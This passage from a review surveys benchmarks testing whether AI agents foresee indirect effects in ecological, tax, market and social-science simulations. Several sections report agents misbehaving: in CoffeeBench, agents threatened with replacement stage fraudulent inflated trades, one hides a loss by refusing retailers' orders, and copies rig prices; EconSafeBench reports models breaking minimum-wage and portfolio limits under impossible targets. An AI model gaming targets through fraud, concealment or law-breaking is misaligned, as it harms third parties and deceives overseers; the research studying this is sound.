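Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected their published examples to illustrate failures and did not report how often the models failed. Some runs went well to the end. The examples therefore show only that these models could run away in this manner.

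A lack of foresight probably doesn't explain the runaway cases. Every action took effect at once, and the model saw the penalty on its next turn. At 227 units above the target, the penalty was 2,270 points, while each unit consumed earned one point. A model that only reacted to its last result would have stopped. An inability to wait doesn't explain these cases either, since the models did wait when there was only one quantity.

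Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may increasingly copy their own recent actions, because the record of those actions fills more and more of the prompt. This would explain the regular patterns, such as amounts that rise by five each time. They also suggest that training may favour maximising a single total, or that long repetition may disturb the model's internal state. Since the tasks can be done without the record, researchers could test the copying explanation by showing the model only the current state. If the drift then disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with current models.

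### A sealed habitat with unknown rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict common sense. In one game, Ecosphere, the player stocks a sealed habitat and then watches for 30 simulated days as the species eat one another, compete and produce waste. The important choices come before the 30 days begin, so a player can't rescue a bad habitat by reacting quickly. But agents can replay the games, with ten attempts at the hardest games and five at the others.

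Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 11 models across all 20 games, averaging 80.1 points on its best attempts and 61.0 on all attempts. The best human player averaged more on best attempts (84.3) but less on all attempts (53.5). The top five people together averaged 75.1 on their best attempts, less than Claude Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues chose the top players by their best attempts, which favours people on that measure.

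Most of this measures learning by trial and error. Kimi K3, for example, averaged 48.0 points with a full record of its earlier attempts and 31.9 without one. The lower score is closer to a measure of foresight, although a model without that record can still learn during an attempt.

Agents that knew the rules did not always plan well. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled them in an order that left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. It already had enough information to predict this. The combined scores cover inns and workplaces as well as habitats, so they are weak evidence about ecology.

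### Farmers along the Amu Darya

The most detailed ecological simulation among these studies models the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), Shi, Frantz and colleagues simulate nine households along the river for 100 years. Each year, every household decides how many fields to irrigate. Water that upstream farmers use does not reach the farms below them or the lake at the river's end. Young fish reach the lake from upstream only if enough water flows into it in May, so too much irrigation also reduces the catch in later years. Households near the lake can lose both their crops and fish.

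Shi and colleagues had language models make the farmers' decisions and told them to be altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. They compared these farmers with an algorithm that finds the best choice for each household given its neighbour's choice. In one version, the algorithm's farmers also paid a Pigouvian tax, a charge meant to reflect the harm that a person's actions do to others. A farmer with s fields, whose neighbour has r fields, paid:

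τ × (s + r) × s

With τ = 0.25 and four fields each, the charge is 0.25 × 8 × 4 = 8. The charge grows faster than the number of fields, which discourages farmers from taking a large share of the water. The table shows what households had after 100 years.

| Who chose the number of fields | Poorest household | Richest household |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, self-interested | −7,133 | 2,850 |
| DeepSeek-R1, altruistic | −1,204 | 1,638 |
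| QwQ-32B, altruistic | −970 | 2,193 |
| Algorithm without tax | −246 | 3,310 |
| Algorithm with tax (τ = 0.25) | 4,042 | 4,620 |

With the tax, every household could both farm and fish throughout the century. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing the incentives works better than telling a language model how to behave. However, they never tested the tax on the language models, so the cases they compare differ in the decision-maker as well as the incentive. The farmers also need no foresight under the tax, because its designer has already included the harm to others in the price.

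The self-interested language models are most fairly compared with the untaxed algorithm, and the poorest households did far worse under the language models. This does not necessarily mean the models predicted the river badly. Shi and colleagues list what they told these farmers: the expected water, past yields, the income a household needs, and the water and money each field requires. The list does not include the lake or the neighbours. An agent given only these facts and asked to choose the best number of fields has little reason to consider the fish.

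Some of the failures did not involve indirect effects. In a related version, the models described the situation as a game before choosing their moves. They always chose to irrigate at least one field, even when a household was sinking into debt. Altruistic instructions did not always help either. In the same version, the poorest household's debt under gpt-oss-20b was more than three times as large with altruistic instructions as with self-interested ones.

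### Sound choices under pressure

An agent that understands the harm may still cause it if its instructions reward something else. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tests whether models keep making ecologically sound choices under pressure. Each of its 40 scenarios offers at least one option that benefits all sides and at least one that brings a quick gain but lasting harm. The pressure rises over six levels. The first is neutral, and at later ones the model is given a single target to meet, threatened with shutdown or told to ignore side effects. The score is the share of the 22 scenarios with irreversible harm in which the model chooses the harmful option.

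Qwen3-30B, an ordinary open model, chose the harmful option about 25% of the time on average across the six levels, and 64% to 77% of the time under the heaviest pressure. Northen and Wang trained three versions of it on further material about the shared interests of people, nature and AI systems. These versions chose the harmful option 0.4% to 8.6% of the time on average, and the most intensively trained one did worst. When the ordinary model was prompted to talk about sustainability but base its decisions on business figures, its rate rose to 97%. The same prompt raised the rate of the most robust trained version only from 0.4% to 6.8%.

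This tests priorities. The scenarios stay the same while the pressure rises, so a model that chooses well at first and badly later knows as much about the consequences as it did before, but has given them less weight or followed an instruction to ignore them. The results therefore don't show whether a model could predict ecological harm that nobody had pointed out.

A model could also score well by refusing to do anything. Northen and Wang check for this with 16 cases in which going ahead is right, such as controlling crop pests. In their comparison of 21 models, the best group already scores close to the minimum, so telling those models apart will require harder scenarios.

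### What these worlds leave out

GovSim has one kind of fish, and leaving more of them in the water always helps the stock. If each of five agents takes a tenth of the fish in the lake, the lake stays full without any agent having to predict anything. Caution works less reliably in real ecosystems, as the smaller cod quotas in the Baltic showed.

Adding a second species to the lake would introduce this difficulty. Suppose the lake contains 10 tons of predators, which eat 10 tons of the smaller fish each month before the smaller fish breed. From a full lake, the agents can then safely catch 40 tons of small fish. If a ban on catching predators lets their population grow to 20 tons, the safe catch falls to 30. If the agents keep catching 40, the small fish drop from 100 tons to 80, then to 40, and are gone after the third month. To avoid this, an agent has to see that a rule protecting one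 species changes how much of another it can catch.

GovSim's agents also know exactly how many fish there are, which no one managing a real fishery does. If they overestimated the stock by 10% every month and caught half of their estimate, they would take 55% of the fish. The stock would shrink by a tenth each month, and after a year only 28% would remain. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real resources are more complicated, and suggest adding growth rates that change and several kinds of resource.

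The Amu Darya model is more realistic because it uses observed water flows and tracks fish in 13 age groups, but the fish all belong to one population and people are their only predators. Ecosphere has a food web, but its rules are invented, so a high score wouldn't show any knowledge of real ecology.

Documented conservation failures would make more realistic questions, but they may appear in a model's training data, and their causes may be disputed, as on Macquarie Island. One compromise is to take the structure of a real food web, rename the species and vary the strengths of the links, so that protecting one species sometimes harms another. An agent that always recommended protection would fail in those cases.

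## Simulated and real markets

The fish in GovSim's lake breed by a fixed rule regardless of who catches them, but in a market, much of an action's indirect effect comes from how other people choose to respond. Rivals match a price cut, customers wait for the next discount, and suppliers raise their prices or go out of business. A simulated market can test whether an agent foresees these reactions only if the simulation includes them, and most include only a few.

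### Taxing workers who respond

The oldest of these simulations are about income tax, where the main indirect effect is that people change how much they work. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and chooses to work 60 × (1 − t) hours a week, where t is the tax rate.

| Tax rate | Hours worked | Earnings | Revenue expected if hours stay at 36 | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | $720 | $288 | $288 |
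| 70% | 18 | $360 | $504 | $252 |

A planner who ignores the change in hours expects the higher tax rate to bring in $216 more, but it brings in $36 less. The direct effect (the new rate on the old hours) is a gain of $216, and the indirect effect (the old rate on the new hours) is a loss of $144. As in Pearl's aspirin example, adding the two gives the wrong answer, in this case a gain of $72. The sum is too high because it applies the extra 30 points of tax to the old earnings, which have fallen by half.

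Economists describe the response by its elasticity, e, the percentage by which income falls when the share that people keep falls by 1%. A formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez uses it to find the best marginal tax rate at income z:

T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the planner gives to extra income for people who earn more than z, and a is larger when few people earn much more than z. If G is 0.5 and a is 2, the best rate is 50% for an elasticity of 0.25 but 33% for an elasticity of 0.5. The elasticity can change when the rates do, so a planner cannot rely on a single measurement of it.

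In the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2020, both the planner and the workers learned by trial and error, and some workers learned to game the tax. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with language models. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, acts as the planner and sets tax rates for up to seven income brackets. Up to 100 other copies play workers, who choose their weekly hours. Each worker has a fixed skill and a persona, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The government shares the revenue equally, and the planner tries to maximise a welfare score that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

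The planner did much better when it gave the workers time to respond. It reached 62% of the estimated best welfare when it changed the rates every 8 steps, 85% when it changed them every 64, and 90% when it changed them every 128 or 256. The 256-step runs had the fewest tax changes, so the improvement did not come from extra attempts. Workers took about 120 steps to settle after a change, so a planner that judged a tax after 8 steps mostly saw its direct effect. The two-year trial on the invented island of cats and rats was misleading for the same reason.

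However, waiting for the response is different from predicting it. The planner is given the scores of earlier rates, and its prompt includes instructions to try various rates and then settle on the best. In one test, removing the instruction to settle lowered its score from 85% to 63%. A score of 90% therefore mostly measures how well the planner searches.

The planner's distance from the true optimum is also uncertain. In the test with seven brackets, the planner's welfare score was 93% above that of the US federal tax schedule. Karten and colleagues then varied the planner's rates and found a schedule that scored 114% above the US one. In a simpler test with three brackets, a schedule from Saez's formula also beat the planner. Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10% to 35% of the optimum, but they found both benchmarks by starting from the planner's own solution, so they may have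 missed a much better schedule.

The use of language models as workers limits the results more seriously. Some of the workers' prompts include coaching, such as a statement that working less reduced their utility and that they should work more. The planner is therefore learning how a small, coached language model responds to tax. Real people may be unable to choose their hours, but they can retire, emigrate or hide income, which these workers cannot. The workers adapt to policy, as Lucas warned people would, but only in the way this language model does. Comparing their responses with those economists have measured after real tax reforms would show whether the planner is solving a realistic problem.

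*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated more of the economy. Its 50 language-model households also decide how much to spend, and prices, wages and interest rates respond, so a tax can affect people through inflation and unemployment. The score was equality multiplied by average household wealth. For the first 40 of 120 simulated months, the language-model planner scored about the same as US federal taxes and a version of Saez's tax formula. After that, it scored higher than both.

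Inflation under the planner settled at about 8%, while the Saez taxes kept it lowest. Wang and colleagues call 8% healthy, although many central banks aim for about 2%. The planner's score did not include inflation, so a planner that foresaw the price rises had no reason to avoid them. Households ended up poorest on average when there were no taxes, which makes the simulation itself hard to trust. Redistribution may have increased spending, or the language-model households may have reacted to the absence of tax in a way that people would not.

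### A platform that wears out its content

The tax planners know what kind of system they are managing, but *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent its goal and not the rules. The agent runs a shop, a freelancer's career or an online content platform. These tasks have no natural end point, but the tests stop after 365 days.

The shop has no rivals. Its customers buy less when prices rise and switch between similar products, so a discount on one drink takes sales from the others, but they don't remember how the shop treated them. The freelancer can burn out from stress. The platform has the clearest indirect effect, because the agent can make the site more stimulating, which keeps users coming back but gradually lowers the quality of the content. Leaving out random noise, the rules are:

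- share of users who return = base + w_c × log(amount of content) + w_q × quality + w_e × engagement
- quality tomorrow = quality − ρ × (quality − its natural level) − η × engagement

If the agent keeps engagement one unit higher, quality settles η/ρ lower. Ignoring quality's other effects, the lasting effect on the share who return is then w_e − w_q × η/ρ. With the invented values w_e = 0.04, w_q = 0.10, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.10, the share rises by 4 percentage points at first but ends up 1 point below where it started. It stays above its starting level for about 15 days, so an agent that judged the change after a week would keep it.

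The models in these tests date from late 2025 and early 2026:

| Player | Shop (final net worth) | Freelancer (income) | Platform (average daily users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,272 | 2,697 | 1,396 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,676 | 1,816 | 1,194 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,844 | 242 | 1,595 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 | 1,434 | 1,096 |
| Three human experts | not tested | not tested | 1,404 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won on the platform by producing 643 pieces of content of middling quality, while the runner-up produced 326 better pieces. Hu and colleagues credit it with recognising that quantity mattered most. It may have done so, but it may simply tend to produce a lot, and nobody asked it for a forecast. Memory also matters a great deal. The agents could see only their last 128 steps, and when the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a searchable store of past experiences, its average net worth in the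 shop rose to 18,939.

### Coherent plans and no action

Some agents fail in business without making any wrong prediction. EcoGym's shop is based on the simulated vending machine in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), where even the best models failed in some runs after misreading a delivery schedule, forgetting an order or getting stuck in an irrelevant loop.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 90-day market in which two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, all run by language models, trade and negotiate. The model under test runs one roaster. In the first version, Claude Haiku 4.5 did nothing on an average of 40 of the 90 days and lost $630, while GPT-5.5, the best model, earned $3,109. A roaster that never acted lost $2,765. Haiku repeatedly wrote sensible assessments and plans, then chose to wait for the next day, a pattern the researchers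 call "idle-drift".

Haiku might have looked like a competent manager to a tester who graded only its written plans. The failure may not be very stable, since the number of idle days varied widely across only three runs, and the researchers had turned reasoning off or down to save money. In a late-2026 revision of the benchmark, a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, took an average of 772 actions and earned $5,040.

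### Who pays for the winner's profit

Unlike players of the Beer Game, the firms in *CoffeeBench* can set prices and bargain, so the simulation can show how suppliers and rivals react. It also includes a simple form of customer loyalty. A retailer gains regular customers for each day it keeps a coffee in stock at an acceptable price, for up to ten days, and loses those customers if it runs out. A roaster that delivers late can therefore reduce future demand for its own coffee by causing a retailer to run out.

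In the revised version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table shows average earnings over 90 days, in thousands of dollars.

| Who ran the tested roaster | Tested roaster | Rival roaster | Both farmers | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
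| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | −1.0 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
| A simple fixed rule | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Nobody (it never acts) | −2.8 | 15.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score, although its lead over GPT-6 Astra is small given that each model had only three runs. But the other five firms together earned about $12,000 less with Sonnet than with Astra. Sonnet's offers for unroasted coffee averaged 15% below the farmers' asking price, compared with 2% to 9% for other models. The farmers turned down more of Sonnet's offers but also lowered their asking prices, and Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram when others paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead was largely a transfer from the farmers, who had only two roasters to sell to.

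The official score includes none of this harm, and even the last column leaves out consumers. Since the simulation already has a rule for how much consumers will pay, it could calculate their gains and losses. It could also run for longer. Farmers who earn almost nothing may eventually stop producing, but 90 days may be too short for that to hurt the roaster who drove down their earnings.

The other firms' reactions, like those of the simulated taxpayers, come from a particular language model. When Sugiura and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one in 30-day games, five tested models finished in the same order, but Astra's average profit more than doubled, from $3,046 to $7,437. The ranking may therefore be fairly robust, but the size of the profit depends heavily on which model runs the other firms.

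### A rule change and the agents' answer to it

In the same simulation, an agent clearly worked out a consequence before acting. Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached a target that no model had met without this threat. When the target was revenue, GPT-6 Astra proposed on the first day that the two roasters sell each other the same amount of coffee at a hugely inflated price. Each would book the sale as revenue, though neither would be better off.

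Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of Astra each made such a trade in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, although it had the same target. Three runs per pairing are too few to estimate rates, but they show that the result depended on the rival's response as well as on the proposal.

When the target was profit instead, Astra correctly predicted in its proposal that the score would count the sale at once, while the coffee it bought would remain an asset until sold. In one run, a roaster then refused orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up the overpriced coffee and exposed the loss. The retailers, which had no part in the scheme, lost their supply.

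The researchers closed the loophole by revaluing leftover stock at market prices when the game ended. Inflated trades became rare, but the two copies of Astra began to influence the market price. Near the end, they stopped selling speciality coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. The researchers had changed a rule without foreseeing how the agents would adapt, which is the mistake these tests are meant to detect in agents. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target in legitimate ways, such as selling below cost.

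### Separating preference from ability

Sonnet may have squeezed the farmers because it did not foresee the harm to them, or because its instructions mentioned only its own profit. A method from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) could help distinguish these explanations. It gives an agent two conflicting goals without saying how to weigh them, and also tests whether the agent can achieve each goal when told to pursue only that one.

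In one test, the agent assigns tasks to workers of differing productivity. Giving the biggest tasks to the best workers raises the company's revenue but makes pay less equal. Scores run from 0, where the agent entirely favours equality, to 1, where it entirely favours revenue. GPT-4o scored 0.07, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.16 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.33. GPT-4o and Claude were over 90% reliable when told to pursue a single goal, so their scores probably reflect how they balanced the two goals. Gemini was only 71% reliable, so its higher score may partly reflect mistakes.

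In a second test, two copies of a model sell competing products and can react to each other's prices. They set prices 300 times, each trying to maximise its own profit. A score of 0 means that they charged the competitive price, and higher scores mean higher prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.42, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.46 and GPT-4o 0.71. An agent might keep its price high because it foresees that a cut would start a price war, or because its current price is already profitable. The score does not show which reason applies, and it leaves out the effect on customers who pay the higher prices.

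These models are from 2024, but the method would work with current ones. In *CoffeeBench*, testers could tell Sonnet to maximise the earnings of all six firms. If the total rose well above $44,000, this would show that Sonnet could take the farmers into account but had not done so when asked to maximise only its own profit. If the total did not rise, Sonnet might not understand how its bargaining affects the other firms.

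### Breaking a rule and failing to foresee a harm

An agent that breaks the law to reach a target also does harm, but avoiding this can require a different ability from anticipating indirect consequences. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) presents EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an agent manages investments, trades, gives financial advice, sets wages or runs an online platform. Each case has a limit that the agent should respect, such as a minimum wage or a ban on hiding fees. Across eight models, the share of actions that broke the limit ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

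In cases with a cap on how much of a portfolio could go into one asset, all eight models refused an explicit request to exceed the cap, but two of them exceeded it in 92% and 94% of cases when given only a target for returns. A safety test that used only harmful requests would have missed these violations.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and raised the target after every ten. In the wage-setting task, the final target was a wage of 2,200 yuan, but the legal minimum was 2,320, so no agent could meet both. Three of the eight models never paid less than the minimum. The other five did so in 47% to 100% of the last ten periods. When the target stayed at its original level, no model broke the law. In the portfolio task, the average violation rate rose from zero to 87.5% as soon as the target became impossible to reach legally.

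An agent can avoid paying an illegal wage without any foresight, because it can compare the wage with the legal limit before it acts. Most of the benchmark's other harms can be avoided in the same way, because the action itself is the violation. Examples include hiding a fee, using private data without permission and offering a woman a lower salary than an equally qualified man. An agent that always checked the limits would therefore get a perfect score even if it had no idea why they existed, and an agent could fail even if it predicted markets very well.

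The portfolio cap comes closer to testing whether an agent anticipates consequences, since it exists to protect investors if one asset collapses. But the benchmark stops when the agent breaches the cap and never simulates a collapse. It also doesn't simulate what happens after wages fall, such as experienced workers leaving. Ling and colleagues chose clear legal limits over a realistic market, which makes their scores easy to verify. To test foresight with the same cases, they could remove the cap, run the market forward with and without a crash, and check whether the agent spreads its investments without being told to.

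### A shop with real customers

In all these simulations, either formulas or language models determine how customers and workers react. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with human customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, the agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers by chat. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's "Project Vend" (2025).

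The customers adapted to the agent's decisions. Staff learned they could talk it into discounts, and some used these to lower prices it had already quoted. One employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and said it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shoppers in EcoGym and *CoffeeBench* could not have exposed this weakness, because they follow a demand formula and cannot ask for a discount.

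A single case like this proves little about foresight. The customers worked for an AI company and some probably enjoyed testing the agent, so ordinary shoppers might have pushed less for discounts. Without a second shop that refused all discounts, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from customers learning to ask for them. The agent also went back to giving discounts after somebody explained the problem, so eagerness to please may explain its behaviour better than a failure to predict.

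Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the business had mostly stopped losing money. By then it had newer models, better tools and a second agent acting as manager, so the improvement cannot be credited to better foresight alone. Researchers could learn more by running two similar shops with different discount policies and having the agent predict, before either opened, how many customers would ask for a lower price in the first week and in the fourth.

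## Predictions of real experiments and social events

The Anthropic shop had real customers but no comparison group. Many social science experiments have real participants and a comparison group, and researchers can ask a model to predict the results before publication. *InterveneBench* tests whether a model can design such a study, while the tests below check whether it can predict the results.

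### Forecasts from a trial's registration

Economists often register a trial publicly before they run it, describing the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave such descriptions to six language models and compared their forecasts with results that came out later. For one question, the models had to predict how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would add to the share of a shop's visitors who buy something.

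The trials measure different outcomes, so Vivalt divides each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome varies between people. If weekly earnings have an SD of $200, a rise of $20 is an effect of 0.1 SD.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD, or about $11 in the earnings example. The mean was higher, at 0.098 SD, because the model was far off on a few papers. Its mean squared error, which gives large misses even more weight, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect of the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

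These figures understate the model's accuracy because the trials' own estimates contain error. Vivalt corrected for this by subtracting the squared standard error of each trial's estimate, much as the excess Brier score leaves out the part due to chance. In the 19 papers where this was possible, Astra's score fell from 0.024 to 0.015. The two simple rules scored 0.032 and 0.038 after the same correction, so Astra's error was less than half that of the better rule.

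The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Errors were larger where the ranges were wider, so a planner could use the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

Vivalt took several steps against contamination:

- Each model forecast only papers whose findings first became public after its training data ended.
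- A search for earlier disclosures, in places such as conference abstracts and authors' web pages, removed further papers. One disclosed outcome was enough to exclude a whole paper.
- The models had no internet access and had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study but did recognise some results from excluded papers, which suggests that this check can work.
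- Vivalt removed each model's most accurately forecast papers, up to about half of the sample. The models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

The last check is the most convincing, because leaked results would produce suspiciously good forecasts for particular papers. Results could still have leaked, for instance if researchers revised a registration after seeing early data.

The sample is selective. Claude Opus 5 drew 14,103 questions from the registrations, but only 1,459 of them closely matched a result that Vivalt could convert to standard deviations. Well-documented trials may also be easier to forecast. The benchmarks are simple rules, so the study does not show how economists would have done on the same questions.

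### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4, an older model, did well on a different measure. In a 2026 *Nature* study, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how people with various backgrounds would respond with and without each treatment, and the difference was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments), but still similar to the correlation for experts' pooled forecasts.

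However, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This can happen even when the correlation is high. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but each prediction is off by as much as a prediction of zero would be. The model would be very useful for choosing the best message, but its uncorrected predictions would be useless for deciding whether any message is worth its cost. Halving the predictions would fix this only if the model exaggerated by a similar factor in the next experiment.

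Other studies score only the direction of an effect. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics. For each conclusion, the model chose between the true finding, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it first listed the deciding factors. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, but guessing only between the two directions might be right nearly half the time, because leading journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect.

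GPT-4o did slightly better on papers published in 2024, after its training data ended, than on older ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not relying on memory. This check is weaker than Vivalt's, because economics papers often circulate for years before a journal publishes them.

They also report that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were hard to predict, but their evidence for this is thin. None of these topics had a significant effect on accuracy by itself, though some did in combination with whether the conclusion was positive or negative in tone. For the most accurate set-up, all the topics and tones together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, no more than might be expected by chance. A clearer pattern is that the models were consistent, getting 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly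 every time. Asking the same question again would therefore not reveal the mistakes.

Many indirect effects are interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as in Pearl's example of a drug that works only alongside aspirin. Interactions seem harder to predict than main effects. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, and *The AI interviewer* reports that the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

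### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Researchers often check simulated respondents by comparing their answers with those of real people, but this can mislead when the goal is to predict an effect. In an invented example, real people's average support for a policy is 30 points without a message and 32 with it. One simulation gives 50 and 52, and another gives 29 and 35. The second simulation's averages are much closer to the real ones, but it puts the message's effect at 6 points instead of 2, while the first gets the effect right.

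Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries did either one of 11 exercises about climate change, such as reading about the scientific consensus, or no exercise. The experiment recorded their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and how much work they did to have trees planted. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) read each person's profile and predicted each outcome on a scale of 0 to 100.

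| Method | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Two simple regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models' answers were almost as realistic as the regressions', but their predicted treatment effects were about twice as far from the measured ones. The measured effects are noisy because each country had on average only about 80 people per exercise, but this noise adds to the errors of both methods and cannot explain the gap. The regressions had a large advantage, though, because they had learned from real answers that the models had not seen. Nobody could fit such a regression before running an experiment, so a forecast of zero effect would have been a fairer comparison.

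When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from six similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the error in the treatment effects rose in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree-planting work, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then their actions, reduced the error in eight of nine comparisons. A researcher who could check the simulated answers only against untreated people would have chosen the prompt that predicted treatment effects less accurately.

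The models also tied action too closely to belief. Among real people, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree-planting work was only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's simulations, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. This matters for indirect effects because a campaign that works by changing beliefs depends on the link between belief and action. A forecaster who overestimates that link will expect the campaign to change behavior more than it does.

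But the tight link between predicted beliefs and actions cannot be the whole problem, since the prompt that tied them most closely also gave the most accurate effects. Telling the model to loosen the link helped in one exercise, made almost no difference in another and made the results much worse in the third. When Li and Ji reversed a message's argument, the predicted effects on belief fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action did not move in a consistent direction. The models seem to have been poor at predicting how a given message would change what people do.

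Claims of progress in simulating people therefore need careful reading. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a model was trained on answers from 210 experiments, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers in unseen studies 26% better than before. The simulated answers became more realistic, but the model's predictions of the experiments' effects could have become more or less accurate. Simulations may also predict an effect correctly even when the answers are unrealistic. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. This would mislead a campaign about whom to target, but the predicted average effect of its message could still be right.

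### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) looks closely at two field trials that promoted Covid-19 vaccination. The Swedish trial tested a payment of 200 kronor and four other measures. The Ghanaian trial tested a health message and two sizes of cash payment in rural villages. In both, official records showed who got vaccinated.

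The researchers tested GPT-4o and four open models. They also trained the open models on related studies, on a pilot consisting of a fifth of the trial, or on both in turn. The table gives all figures in percentage points, including the error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecast | Effect of the Swedish payment | Error over five Swedish effects | Error over three Ghanaian effects |
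|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 4.7 | | |
| No effect | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Open models, untrained | 0.2 to 8.4 | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| Trained on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on both | 0.9 to 4.1 | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |

The predictions of the four models trained on related studies were inconsistent. For the same payment, they were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The training material may partly explain this, because it contained only two cash incentives whose effect on behaviour was known. One had raised vaccination by one point, and a labelling error made the other look harmful.

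Training on the pilot made the simulated vaccination rates realistic, but the models mostly copied the pilot, including its chance errors. In Ghana, they learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which was of little use in other villages.

The low errors in the last two rows are not evidence of skill. Batistoni and colleagues calculated that chance variation in the trial results alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. Someone who knew the true effects could therefore have scored no better than someone who predicted no effect. The trials are too small to identify a good forecaster, though they can identify a very bad one. Vivalt's test avoids this problem by averaging over hundreds of effects.

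GPT-4o's estimate for the Swedish payment, 4.2 points, is close to the 4.7 points found in the part of the trial that Batistoni and colleagues set aside for testing. However, it matches the figure that the original researchers published for the whole trial, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

### Why the studies disagree

The best results come from new models that forecast the effect directly, and the worst from older or smaller models that simulated people one at a time. Because the model and the method changed together, we cannot tell from these studies how much each one matters.

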